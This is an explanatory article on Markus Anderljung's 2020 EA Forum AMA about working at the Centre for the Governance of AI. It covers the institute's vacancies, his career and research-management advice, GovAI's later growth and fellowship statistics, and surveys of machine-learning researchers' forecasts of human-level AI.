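# Markus Anderljung's 2020 EA Forum AMA on working in AI governance

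## What was the AMA, and whom was GovAI trying to hire?

On 21 September 2020 Markus Anderljung, a project manager at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, opened a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum inviting questions while GovAI was hiring. The opening post of his *AMA* (2020) gave the vacancies and their deadlines, some recent GovAI publications, a summary of his career, and a list of his "potentially unusual views", which someone had encouraged him to write down to start a discussion. Readers asked about the jobs, research and policy, and he replied, often at length.

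Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good, and the EA Forum is its main place for public discussion. An AMA ("Ask Me Anything") is a post whose author takes questions from readers in the comments. The format came from Reddit, according to EA Forum's *Ask Me Anything*. Gertler (2021), the forum's head moderator, wrote in *Running an AMA on the EA Forum* that anyone could host one, and that hosts could choose a narrow window for answering and skip questions.

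An AMA is a looser kind of source than an essay. Anderljung was two years into his job and hedged many of his answers ("my guess is", "I'm not quite sure"). The thread was also small, with 24 comments including his own replies. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who directed a programme for research scholars at the same Oxford institute, had drawn 80 a few weeks earlier.

### The field, the institute and the man

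AI governance was a young field in 2020, and the people in it were still arguing about what the term covered. Four days before the AMA, GovAI's director, Allan Dafoe, posted an essay on the forum called *AI Governance*, which Anderljung linked to. Dafoe (2020) described the subject as how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with advanced AI. This covered how people make decisions about the technology and which institutions would help them decide well. He called the field new and relatively neglected.

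In another forum exchange from around the same time, a reader offered a shorter definition, guessing that AI governance meant all the non-technical work that AI risk requires. Anderljung replied, in *All of MarkusAnderljung's Comments + Replies*, that this was "basically my favourite definition", though he granted that defining a thing by what it is not is rarely satisfying. He also gave a fuller definition, which he thought came from Dafoe or their colleague Jade Leung. Its descriptive half covers the context and institutions that shape how developers and users of AI behave, and its normative half covers how people ought to handle the transition.

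The reader doubted that all this belonged together. Studying nuclear weapons might help someone worried about a secret state project to build AI, but the reader did not see what it would teach anyone about inequality in an economy full of AI companies. Anderljung agreed that a person worried about one of those problems should not start by studying the other. But he still thought a broad heading was useful for the time being, because the problems require overlapping expertise, and he expected people to form sub-fields as the subject grew.

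GovAI was part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford. FHI described its work as "big-picture questions for human civilization" in a job advertisement published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *The Future of Humanity Institute is hiring a high-impact project manager* (2013). According to GovAI's own history, Dafoe founded the centre under that name in 2018, as the successor to an Oxford programme of 2017 and a Yale research group of 2016. More recently, in the announcement of its Washington office, GovAI (2026) dated its founding to the Yale group.

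Anderljung joined GovAI in 2018 in a non-research role. He had studied history and philosophy of science at Cambridge, where he ran the local group of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. He had then worked as a management consultant at EY in Stockholm and as executive director of EA Sweden, where one project promoted representation for future generations. By 2020 he was also helping with GovAI's research, including surveys of what the public and machine-learning researchers thought about AI.

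In 2021 DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, offered Dafoe a senior role. Anderljung explained in GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* that Oxford would not let Dafoe hold both posts, and that GovAI's status as a university centre depended on his position there. The group left the university. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates its independence to June 2021 and the relaunch announcement to 29 October. FHI closed in April 2024.

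Anderljung stayed with GovAI and moved towards policy and research. At the relaunch GovAI named him Head of Policy and a research fellow. In the spring of 2022 he and a colleague, Jonas Schuett, spent a few months on loan to a British government unit, thinking about AI regulation. CNAS's *Markus Anderljung* gives his title there as Senior AI Policy Specialist in the Cabinet Office. He has also been GovAI's deputy director, according to Lawfare's *Markus Anderljung*. By early 2026, when GovAI published its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), he was Director of Policy and Research and had served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In late November 2026 GovAI's *Team* listed him as Principal Researcher and John Halstead as Director of Research.

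### Four openings

The most urgent vacancy was for a chief executive of the Future of Humanity Foundation, a new organisation that was to support FHI. Applications closed on 28 September, a week after the post went up. GovAI's own opening, for a project manager to work alongside Anderljung, closed two days later.

FHI also wanted researchers for all its groups. It advertised the GovAI posts at three grades (researcher, research fellow and senior research fellow), invited candidates from a broad set of disciplines, and set a deadline of noon on 19 October (Future of Humanity Institute, 2020). The contracts ran for two years. Anderljung told a reader that FHI could extend them for people who fitted in well if it had the money, which he expected it to have for the next couple of years.

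The fourth opening was the GovAI Fellowship, a three-month research placement for people who wanted to learn about the field and find out whether the work suited them. GovAI expected to open applications within a month or so, and the fellowship would probably start in January or July 2021. GovAI now runs a much larger version of the program as its Seasonal Fellowships.

Anderljung also named the kinds of expertise he wanted more of at GovAI. One was institutional design, such as how to set up the next body like Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. Another was turning research into policy proposals, such as a system for monitoring the computing power that AI developers use. He also named AI forecasting and the relevant parts of history and economics.

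Some commenters were already candidates. One had drafted an FHI application on how EU rules spread abroad, missed the deadline, and continued the project in his own time. Anderljung suggested the fellowship, and another commenter said the researcher posts were still open. Someone else asked whether FHI had contacted the people on the longlist for its research scholar positions. Anderljung was not on that committee, but he guessed that a large number of applications had caused delays, and he passed on an email address.

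### One job in seven parts

Anderljung could not really say what a typical week would look like for the new project manager, because it depended on whom GovAI hired. He and the new hire would divide up his existing portfolio according to that person's skills and interests, and perhaps add to it. He listed seven parts of the portfolio, which covered a surprisingly wide range for one job.

Operations came first, including budgeting, fundraising, reporting to funders, setting up a new office, maintaining a website, and arranging the contracts and visas GovAI needed to spend its money as it wished. FHI's central staff handled much of the administrative work.

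Team management meant holding regular check-ins, team meetings and events, and generally making sure that colleagues were doing well and getting work done. Recruitment covered the hiring rounds, but Anderljung also built relationships with people GovAI might want to hire later, by inviting them to visit or give talks, and helped new arrivals settle in. He had supervised several of the fellows.

Outreach consisted of talks and events, in particular a series of webinars that he thought the new person could take over. Conferences might follow.

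Research management ranged from checking that a project was on schedule to giving detailed feedback, steering the project, deciding where and how to publish, and even co-authoring the paper. Anderljung warned that this work required a lot of context and understanding of the field.

GovAI had barely begun its policy engagement, and mostly watched for and responded to openings that looked especially valuable. Anderljung wanted this work to become more deliberate, with GovAI choosing some policy goals and then working out how to make them more likely. The last part was strategy, deciding with Dafoe and the rest of the team what GovAI should spend its time on.

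He expected a newcomer to start with operations, team management, recruitment and events. As the person absorbed more context, they would take on policy engagement, research management, strategy and any new projects the team thought of. He listed recruitment at both stages, presumably because a capable organiser can run a hiring round in the first month but needs some knowledge of AI governance to judge whether a candidate would make a good researcher in the field.

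The sequence made the job a way into the field for someone who did not yet know it well. But the hire had to be content handling visas and budgets at first and skilled enough to criticise research drafts later, and someone suited to one might not suit the other. Anderljung had managed both, which may have made the combination look more natural than it was.

### What he wanted in a research manager

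A reader asked which skills and traits research project management calls for, and Anderljung gave five. He added that he had probably missed others.

Understanding the research was probably the most important. A manager has to see how a project connects with related questions and have a considered view of why it matters. Ideally, he thought, the manager could contribute to the research directly. That usually takes a lot of reading and conversations with researchers.

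He put common sense and wide knowledge next. Managers often help by noticing that someone elsewhere has worked on a related problem, which a person with narrow interests would miss. They need common sense for practical questions, such as where to publish and how a project might go wrong.

The third trait was a set of epistemic virtues, or habits of mind that help people reach the truth. Anderljung mentioned humility and calibration, which means being as confident as one's track record justifies. Researchers need these virtues anyway, but he wanted managers to have them too because a new researcher may learn them mainly from their manager.

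People skills were "very important". A manager helps people become better researchers by finding out what motivates them and what tends to block them, and has to deal with conflicts between collaborators.

The fifth item on his list was what he called inclination. Some people would rather work a little on many questions than spend months on one. They are better at supplying ideas, structure and feedback than at producing all the research themselves, and they don't mind staying in the background while the researchers get the attention. Anderljung treated this as a temperament that suits a particular job, though an academic department might see it only as a lack of focus.

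When GovAI advertised such a job in 2025, Anderljung's first requirement had become optional. GovAI wanted someone to be the "operational backbone" of a research team that it planned to expand from about 15 full-time researchers to more than 25. GovAI's *Research Manager* listed organisational skill near the top of its selection criteria. Experience of research or of managing it was "a strong plus", and knowledge of AI governance was desirable but not mandatory.

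The change probably had more to do with GovAI's size than with a change of mind. In 2020 the manager had to edit and critique research, and occasionally co-author it. By 2025 GovAI had a research editor and a director of research to help judge quality, and the team needed someone to run mentoring, feedback and progress-tracking for a couple of dozen people. The fourth trait he listed changed least, as the duties still included regular one-to-one meetings with the research scholars, who spend a year at GovAI, and holding researchers accountable for their projects.

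### The trouble with "operations"

People in Anderljung's circles tended to use "operations" for every job that was not research. One of the "unusual views" in his post was that they should stop, though he admitted that he did it too. He complained that the word "clumps together many different skills and traits", and that people probably undervalue those skills as a result.

His own portfolio is the best argument for the first half of that, since operations in the strict sense was one of its seven parts. Someone who is good at grant reports may be bad at helping a stuck researcher get back to work, and neither skill has much to do with choosing policy goals. An organisation that advertises for "operations" when it needs one of these skills will attract the wrong applicants, and people with the right skills may not realise it needs them.

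The second half of his complaint, that the label leads people to undervalue the work, is harder to establish, because Anderljung said only "probably" and gave no evidence. His own favourite definition of AI governance was also a "not" definition, covering whatever in AI risk is not technical. He defended it by saying the field was too young to divide. Similar reasoning could justify the label "operations" at an organisation so small that one project manager did seven jobs.

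GovAI has grown since then. Its team page in late November 2026 lists 60 people, about half of them in jobs other than researcher, and specialists now do most of Anderljung's old work. The match below is rough because job titles only partly describe what people do.

| Part of the 2020 job | Closest posts at GovAI, late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Operations | Head of operations, operations manager, office manager, general counsel, an operations specialist and two associates |
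| Team management | People operations manager and two associates |
| Recruitment | Two hiring specialists, a hiring associate, and a manager and a specialist for talent systems |
| Outreach | Head of community and partnerships, community associate, communications strategist |
| Research management | Director of research, five research managers, senior research editor |
| Policy engagement | Policy advisor, with researchers doing much of the work themselves |
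| Strategy | Executive director, chief of staff |

The same specialists seem to be in demand across the wider field. In late November 2026, GovAI's openings page listed operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals among the most sought-after roles. The list uses "operations" for only one of these kinds of work, no longer for all of them, as Anderljung had asked.

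GovAI has also created an Applied Track for such people in its UK summer fellowship. It said in its annual report that it was trying out the track in 2026 because demand for them was growing, and it has since advertised the track again for 2027. Fellows spend three months on a non-research project proposed by GovAI or a partner organisation. Past projects have come from the British government's AI Security Institute and the funders Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, among others. GovAI looks for experience in fields such as communications, events, fundraising and research management. It directs anyone who wants to take research to policymakers to the Research Track, because its researchers do their own policy engagement.

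All this supports Anderljung's view that the skills are distinct and that the field needs them. It is weaker support for his suspicion that a careless word had held them back. GovAI gave no figures for the demand, and a field growing this fast would run short of managers and organisers whatever people called them. GovAI grew from around 30 full-time staff to 40 during 2025. The old habit has not quite gone either, as the same page of openings invites people interested in operations, events and project management to apply for "non-research roles".

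## How did he advise people to enter the field and build a career?

Most of Anderljung's career advice in the thread was for people who wanted to do research. His most fully argued suggestion was that beginners should first work on somebody else's project. Newcomers who offer to support a senior researcher's existing agenda are useful from the start and get to see how an experienced person thinks about a problem, whereas those who pitch their own idea are asking a busy person for help. He called working as a research assistant to a great researcher one of the best ways to "learn the ropes".

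Research assistantships can be hard to spot. Anderljung later told an undergraduate on the forum that researchers often arrange them informally, without advertising them, and that a good way in might be to start by reading the work of someone interesting.

The GovAI Fellowship was the more formal route, though he warned that GovAI got many more good applications than it could accept. Anyone who wasn't accepted could still get plenty of feedback on independent work, and he offered to read a draft by the commenter studying the spread of EU rules. He advised the commenter to spend significant time on writing clearly, so that a reader at FHI could quickly see whether the piece was relevant to them. GovAI's *Annual Report 2020* later postponed the opening of fellowship applications to spring 2021, so people who took his advice to wait for the fellowship waited longer than he had expected.

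A third option was a research post at FHI. A reader with more technical interests asked how a postdoc there would compare with standard academic paths. Anderljung guessed that FHI was a great choice for people who planned to keep working on the kinds of topics it studied. They could try to stay longer than two years, or treat the job as a two-year postdoc and then do important research elsewhere, as Owain Evans, Jan Leike and Miles Brundage had.

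Anderljung acknowledged that all three of his examples had gone on to research jobs outside universities. GovAI listed two of them, Leike and Brundage, at OpenAI by the end of 2020. The examples are good evidence that working at FHI could lead to a job at an AI company, but they don't show how a university hiring committee would view two years there, which was closer to the reader's question. He also chose the examples himself, and all three were successes. FHI has since closed, so this option is gone. The nearest equivalents at GovAI are a one-year visiting post as a research scholar and a two-year renewable contract as a research fellow, which is for experienced researchers.

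The same reader wanted to know what technical people could do for AI governance. "There are lots!" Anderljung replied, and he described three kinds of contribution:

- They can solve technical problems that make governance easier. His examples were verification of AI systems, technical safety research, and the Cooperative AI agenda, which studies how to build AI that cooperates well and helps others to cooperate.
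- They can work on policy themselves. A technical background helps a person think the problems through, and policymakers take its owner more seriously.
- They can influence other AI researchers, by shaping professional norms in favour of safe development and deployment. He thought technical people were uniquely placed to do this.

### Trying the work out first

In the 2020 conversation *Fireside Chat*, Anderljung and Ben Garfinkel, then a GovAI researcher and now head of the organisation, discussed an earlier stage, when a person does not yet know whether the work suits them. Anderljung advised anyone wondering whether to do something to do a bit of it, so a would-be researcher should try a small piece of research. Students could use a bachelor's or master's dissertation for this. Some people were also considering PhDs in the area, which he thought might be a good way to expand the field.

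He said plainly that there were few jobs. GovAI awarded ten fellowships a year, and there were similar openings at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and junior roles at DeepMind and OpenAI. He estimated that there were probably fewer than a dozen such roles a year, so he encouraged people to think much more broadly, for instance about companies like Microsoft and Facebook that were starting to build ethics and policy teams.

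He also told newcomers to read everything GovAI and similar institutions published, and to read it critically. He said the authors might be smart but "aren't oracles", and that readers should build their own picture of how the world could go.

Neither Garfinkel nor Anderljung had followed a path that others could easily copy. Garfinkel entered the field because Dafoe was looking for research assistants when few people were interested, and he joked that his advice to his past self would be to "get really lucky". Anderljung had applied to several organisations, including GovAI, as a management consultant who understood the research.

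Anderljung had suggested to the same undergraduate that she could pick an open question from a paper or research agenda and try to answer it alone. Michael Aird, who led an AI governance team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, later qualified this advice. He generally recommended that people put most of their effort into applying for jobs, finding mentors and joining training programmes. He saw independent research as a test of fit that should take a few days at weekends, not a few months, or as a fallback for people whose applications had not yet worked out or who were waiting to hear back. He allowed for exceptions, but thought most people do better with structure, mentorship and feedback.

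The two positions are compatible, since Anderljung had only said to do "a bit". Aird's version protects people from spending half a year alone on a question that a supervisor would have quickly advised them to drop. But a very short test mostly shows whether someone enjoys the work. Anderljung believed that most of a person's impact in a role comes after the first year, and a few weekends of work are little help in predicting that.

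### Habits for doing the research

When a reader asked what makes for good research management, including managing oneself, Anderljung said he had no deep insights but listed advice he fairly often gave researchers and himself.

He wanted people to consider many ideas before committing to one. New fellows often had to write out at least five and rate each for fit, importance, excitement and tractability. Once they had chosen, he advised deciding early what kind of piece to write, because a journal article and a policy brief differ in length and style and draw on different literature. Reworking a piece from one style to another could take up to 20 hours.

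He recommended outlining early and often, and starting to write before it feels comfortable, because ideas often seem clearer in the head than they are. People who find it hard to begin could dictate, explain the argument aloud to a friend, or write without editing until a timer goes off. He also urged people to discuss their ideas with others and make a proper effort to find out what earlier thinkers had written on the question.

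Anderljung considered clear writing "hugely valuable". He thought that readers often overlook good research because it is too hard to follow, and that trying to write plainly often exposes problems in an argument.

He put quality ahead of quantity because the impact of research is probably heavy-tailed, meaning that a few pieces account for most of it, and because people have "okay means" of judging a piece's quality in advance. The argument needs both reasons, since if people couldn't judge quality in advance, a heavy tail would be a reason to write many pieces and hope that one mattered.

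Anderljung said that the people whose feedback is most valuable tend to have the least time, so he advised researchers to make commenting easy. They could tell a reader which parts to read and what to think about, or send only the questions that fall within the reader's expertise. Some people prefer to comment on a call or after hearing a talk, and he advised accommodating them.

Several of these practices continue in GovAI's current fellowship. The *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* gives fellows two weeks to explore the field before they settle on a proposal, and research managers help them choose what kind of output to aim for.

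### How long to stay in one job

One of the "unusual views" in Anderljung's opening post was that effective altruists underestimate specialisation. He wanted more people to become experts in a narrow domain and then make that expertise useful to the wider community. He added that most of the impact in a role comes after the first year.

Lukas Finnveden, a commenter, thought most effective altruists would already agree with a threshold as low as one year. He asked whether the gains keep accumulating after that, or whether someone who changes roles every three years would achieve at least half as much as someone who stays in one. Anderljung agreed about the threshold and said his real view was probably stronger.

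He argued that a person's skill in a role keeps growing for several years, presumably at a slowing rate, but that their impact might keep growing just as fast, or faster, if there are thresholds to cross. He thought research was like this, because the very best piece on one topic is worth much more than five mediocre pieces on different topics. He could imagine the same being true of organisations.

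A toy model, which is not Anderljung's or Finnveden's and uses made-up numbers, shows how much depends on this. Suppose a person's skill after *t* years in a role is 1 − e^(−t/2), where 1 is the maximum. Skill is then 0.39 after one year, 0.78 after three and 0.99 after nine. One person stays in a role for nine years, while another spends three years in each of three roles and starts each with zero skill.

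If impact is proportional to skill, each person's total impact is the area under their skill curve. The stayer's total is 7.02 and the switcher's is 4.34, about 62% as much, so the answer to Finnveden's question is clearly yes. If impact is instead proportional to the cube of skill, a smooth substitute for Anderljung's thresholds, someone with a skill of 0.78 has less than half the impact of someone at the maximum. The totals are then 5.40 and 1.59, so the switcher achieves only about 29% as much as the stayer.

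Most people keep some of their skill when they switch, so assuming they start from zero each time is harsh. The table also includes a switcher who keeps half of their skill at each move.

| Switcher's total as a share of the stayer's | Impact proportional to skill | Impact proportional to skill cubed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing carries over | 62% | 29% |
| Half of skill carries over | 80% | 51% |

Finnveden's "at least half" claim is therefore wrong only when impact rises steeply with skill and little of that skill transfers. These conditions may fit a move from AI policy to animal welfare better than a move between two AI policy jobs.

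Anderljung came close to saying this himself when he allowed that people might get many of the gains of specialising by staying in the same field or organisation while their responsibilities grow. His own career fits this concession better than the original claim. He has been at GovAI since 2018 but has moved from project management to policy and then to research.

He also considered how changing jobs early in a career affects career capital, meaning the skills, reputation and contacts that make a person more useful later. Moving often makes less sense for someone who wants career capital specific to, say, one cause or type of role, and also where few organisations compete in the area. Ideally, he thought, people in a community that coordinates its members' careers would build narrower expertise and change jobs less often, presumably because they could rely on each other for the skills they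 lacked. He did not say how close effective altruism was to that ideal, and specialising is risky if others don't fill the gaps.

### Recruiting people who already have careers

Anderljung wanted effective altruists to aim more of their community-building at professionals with at least a few years' experience. They would need much less training, and their own field had already selected them for their ability to contribute to it. Asked which fields he meant, he said none in particular.

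Anderljung didn't think anyone had tried hard enough to persuade people with established careers to change direction. For example, someone with over a decade of experience might feel out of place in effective altruism groups, whose members tended to be very young. He agreed with the usual objection that students were much easier to move, since they can still switch subjects, while a professor has a research agenda and a civil servant may have a mortgage.

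He suggested finding senior researchers who worked on neighbouring topics and seemed interested, and offering them a research agenda, excellent collaborators and perhaps funding. He also suggested specialist conferences to show people how their existing research fitted in. Both ideas reduce what these researchers have to give up, which is a sensible reply to the objection. But he didn't estimate how many would join the field, and the case for recruiting them depends on that number. If persuading one expert takes as much effort as persuading ten students, recruiters might do better with the students.

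GovAI moved slowly towards his position. In 2023 it still aimed its summer fellowship at early-career researchers. It raised the possibility of a programme for mid- to late-career people moving in from adjacent fields in its *Annual Report 2023*, and promised in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) to pilot a Senior Visiting Fellowship in 2025. In November 2026 GovAI was still describing a senior visitor programme as something a new member of staff might pilot.

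GovAI has opened its existing fellowship to experienced researchers and policy professionals as well as beginners. The post is full-time and in person in London, and pays £12,000 for three months, but GovAI can sometimes adjust these terms for exceptional senior candidates who could not otherwise take part.

Participants in the US AI Policy Program keep their jobs, so it avoids the problem of moving people. GovAI (2026) opened the autumn round to executive and legislative branch staff and think-tank researchers of varying seniority, who need not already cover AI at work. The programme takes about five hours a week for twelve weeks, with evening classes. To list it on a résumé, participants must attend nine of the twelve sessions, write a short policy memo or op-ed, and pass an interview-based exam. An earlier, remote version was much smaller than the fellowship, and 16 people completed it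 in 2025, according to GovAI.

Some professionals do move fully into the field. Calvin Duff spent a decade in the British Foreign Office, including a posting as vice consul in Hong Kong, before he took a GovAI winter fellowship. There he studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI. IAPS, an AI policy institute, now lists him as a senior fellow in its *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. A new graduate would have needed years to gain his Cantonese and his experience of reporting on national security trials.

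GovAI noticed a growing number of mid- to late-career applicants in 2024. This supports Anderljung's view that professionals are more open to changing fields than people assumed. It is weaker evidence for his methods of recruiting them, because AI had become far more prominent since 2020 and many may have moved without being asked.

### What happened to the fellowship

The fellowship is the only one of his entry routes with decent statistics. GovAI recalled that one early cohort had just four people and very little structure. The programme has grown every year since 2022.

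| Year | Fellows | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 10 | – |
| 2022 | 12 | – |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | 74 (or 81) | 18,000 |
| 2026 | about 100 planned | – |

Both figures for 2025 come from GovAI's annual report, which gives 74 in Garfinkel's introduction and 81 in the section on talent. The 2026 plan looks plausible because GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) reports 36 fellows in that cohort alone, as many as in all of 2024.

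The number of places has multiplied, but the number of applicants has grown faster. GovAI received about 28 applications for each fellow in 2023, an acceptance rate of a little under 4%, and well over 200 in 2025, a rate below half a percent. These ratios are rough because people may apply in one year and start in the next. For comparison, ERA's *Hiring Retrospective* reported that a similar fellowship accepted 5% of its applicants in 2023.

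GovAI selects for quality of work, relevant expertise, judgement and fit with the team, and has no strict degree requirements. In assessing quality of work, it looks especially for strong reasoning and clear, concise writing. By judgement, it means the ability to choose between research directions and sense which are feasible. Anderljung's habits of writing plainly and scoring five ideas against each other would be decent practice for both. Candidates submit a written application and may then take a 20-minute automated reasoning test. Those who get through do a paid work test, followed by an interview and reference checks.

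Even so, GovAI said in *Hiring Manager*, a 2025 job advertisement, that it was getting progressively harder to identify the best cohort and that it was short of vetting capacity. When the odds of acceptance are this low, a rejection is very weak evidence about whether an applicant would be good at the work.

Most of those who do get in have stayed in the field. GovAI found that a year after their fellowship ended, about 60% of alumni had a longer-term AI governance role. Most of the rest were in graduate education, temporary posts or other fields, including AI safety more broadly. In an earlier GovAI alumni survey, the average respondent estimated that the programme had sped up their career by a year and raised their future impact by 50%.

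GovAI used Lennart Heim's career to promote its talent programmes. He arrived as a winter fellow with limited experience, became a research scholar and then a staff researcher, and within two years was a leading figure in research on how governments can use computing power to govern AI. He then left to lead a team at RAND, the American research organisation. He specialised early and stayed with one subject, much as Anderljung recommended.

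None of this shows that the advice works. The number of places depends on funding and employers' demand for staff, and would have grown whether or not the fellowship helped its participants. The 60% figure has no comparison group, and people who can beat hundreds of other applicants might well have found jobs in AI governance anyway. The alumni's estimates of their own progress rely on guesses about what would have happened without the programme, and alumni have reason to think well of it. GovAI has built a database of what its alumni do next, but it would learn more by also tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected.

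## What research did he want done, and what came of it?

Another of the "unusual views" in Anderljung's opening post was that a vast amount of important research never gets done because people don't find it interesting enough. A reader asked which fields he meant, and whether something systematic led effective altruists to overlook them. Anderljung thought so. He said that people get excited about conceptually hard work, and that many of them have "philosophical mathsy minds", so empirical research gets neglected. He added that this research was not inherently uninteresting.

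His three examples were collecting important data series, writing rigorous historical case studies, and getting to know one important actor thoroughly. For the last, he imagined a China specialist who deeply understands animal welfare or longtermism, the view that the long-run future matters a great deal morally.

Taste may explain the neglect, but so may the time and labor that empirical research takes. Anderljung's example of a data series was a survey that went out in September 2019. The resulting paper is dated June 2022 and has seven authors, who thank four research assistants. Someone with a good conceptual idea can post an essay within weeks. If time and labor are the main obstacle, money and staff will do more for empirical research than telling people it is interesting.

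### Asking the same people twice

In the survey, machine-learning researchers predicted when AI would match or exceed human workers. Researchers had answered such questions before, but Anderljung believed nobody had asked the same person the same question twice, some time apart. This matters because two surveys of different people can give different dates even if no one has changed their mind, for instance because many optimists have joined the field.

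He thought the first survey of this kind dated from around 2005. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which he co-authored, counted 19 earlier surveys, the first published in 1972.

The work started from a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts. Her team wrote to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

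In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 respondents from 2016. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to usable answers from 2016. These 49 formed the panel, which answered the 2016 question in its original wording. The team also contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences. Of these, 524 replied and 289 gave usable forecasts of human-level AI. The new group was asked about a slightly lower bar, machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

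Each respondent gave three points on a curve. Half named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the others gave the probability for three fixed horizons, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The team fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two parameters (shape and scale), to each person's three points. The group forecast is the curve with the median shape and the median scale, so a few people who answer "in 10,000 years" hardly affect it.

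The table puts the results beside those of two later surveys by AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports both surveys, which averaged the individual curves instead. That method gives 2061 for the 2016 survey.

| Survey | Who answered | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 conference authors | 2058 |
| 2019, new group | 289 conference authors | 2060 |
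| 2019, panel | 49 people from the 2016 survey | 2076 (2062 when first asked) |
| 2022 | Authors from the same two conferences | 2060 |
| 2023 | 1,714 authors from six venues | 2047 |

The panel's forecast had apparently moved 14 years later in a little over three years. But the change was not statistically significant, and it looks weaker still because it rests on the 22 people who were asked for probabilities. Their median chance of high-level machine intelligence within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Among the 27 who were asked for years, the median wait for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, which moves the date slightly closer.

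The wording of the question also affects the answers more than most real changes of opinion do. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that people who gave probabilities put the 50% point 34 years away, while people who gave years put it 17 years away. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116. The absolute dates therefore deserve little trust. Changes between surveys with identical wording are more informative, which is a good reason to repeat the surveys, as Anderljung wanted. The 50% date barely moved from 2016 to 2022, then shifted by 13 years in a single year, the one in which ChatGPT became famous.

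The panel has been less influential than the surveys of new people. AI Impacts wrote in its 2022 results that much of the 2019 data was not comparable because the wording had changed. Anderljung pointed out in the comments that the panel had answered the original question. Zach Stein-Perlman, who worked on the 2022 survey, agreed and said his team had asked "a mostly-new set of humans".

Nobody can score the main forecast yet, but the respondents were too cautious about some of the earlier milestones. In 2023 they expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. It took three years. Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The 2019 group was also too cautious,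 though by less. It gave a 50% chance that AI would beat professional testers at all Atari games by 2024, and DeepMind announced a system that reached the human benchmark about six months after that forecast.

### History and China

Anderljung said that historical case studies tended to inform his view of the world, "for better or worse", but that he knew of nobody in effective altruism who spent a significant amount of time on them. In his opening post, however, he mentioned GovAI research on what AI governance can learn from the governance of earlier powerful technologies.

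The best later example, Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), fits both this wish and his third one. Ding, a political scientist who now sits on GovAI's board, used case studies of past industrial revolutions to assess the competition between the United States and China. He argued that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy than from inventing it first. Ding had been writing about Chinese AI at GovAI since before the AMA, so the book is hardly a result of Anderljung's appeal.

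GovAI still seems to do little of either kind of work compared with its other research. Its annual report lists 28 publications for 2025. None has China in its title, and the only one with an obviously historical subject traces British AI policy. Titles are a crude measure, and GovAI also uses history in other work, such as a report on bioterrorism that draws on past attacks. It has also studied China's relations with other countries, co-hosting a roundtable in September 2025 on whether Britain could help the United States and China to cooperate. But Anderljung had in mind something more substantial than a roundtable or a case study that informs a model. Calvin Duff, the former diplomat whose fellowship project covered Chinese online debate about AI, is closer to the specialist he described, though Duff acquired that expertise in the Foreign Office.

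These two examples differ from the surveys for a good reason. A team with the money can run a survey in a few months and then repeat it, but someone who wants to understand China needs to know the language and read for years, and the first useful result may come long after a grant or fellowship has ended.

### The public as a powerful actor

A commenter who wanted to repeat an American survey of attitudes to AI in Australia asked whether local data would help anyone to have influence. Anderljung thought the data would mainly help people understand the "strategic landscape". If AI does not look radically different from other technologies, he expected the public to have a powerful role in how societies govern it, as it had with nuclear power, nuclear weapons and genetically modified crops. Drawing on the book *The Technology Trap*, he added that popular resistance may have delayed the industrial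 revolution.

He also thought it was important to understand how to shape or use public opinion for the better, but he doubted this was a high-leverage opportunity. He didn't say why, but his examples suggest a reason. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops both had rich and determined promoters who failed for decades to win over much of Europe.

He was particularly keen on counterfactual history, such as what would have had to be different for people to accept nuclear power or genetically modified crops, and whether anyone could have predicted the resistance. The usefulness of the surveys depends on the answer to the second question. If polls in the 1950s would have given no warning of the later movement against nuclear power, today's polls about AI may give little warning either.

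The commenter had also asked whether new surveys or syntheses of old ones would add more, and Anderljung's reply did not choose between them. GovAI has since done both. A survey listed on GovAI's profile of Anderljung covered more than 13,000 people in 11 countries and found that overwhelming majorities in Europe and the United States favored managing AI carefully. In January 2025, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues published a synthesis, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, which focuses on Britain and the United States and covers topics such as fear of job losses. According to GovAI, it came with a database of results from more than 200 studies.

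The database is the sort of unglamorous resource that Anderljung said people neglect. However, its studies date from 2014 to 2023, and far more people have used AI since then. Unless someone keeps adding newer studies, it will only show what people thought of AI when they had little experience with it.

### Is most AI risk structural?

Anderljung's boldest claim about what to study was that most AI risk is structural, meaning it comes from how AI changes incentives, power or the economy rather than from accidents or deliberate misuse. He gave three examples: unemployment caused by technology could lead to political instability, competitive pressure could do harm, and a fall in the value of labour could undermine liberal values. No one in the thread asked him about this claim, so he never gave his reasons.

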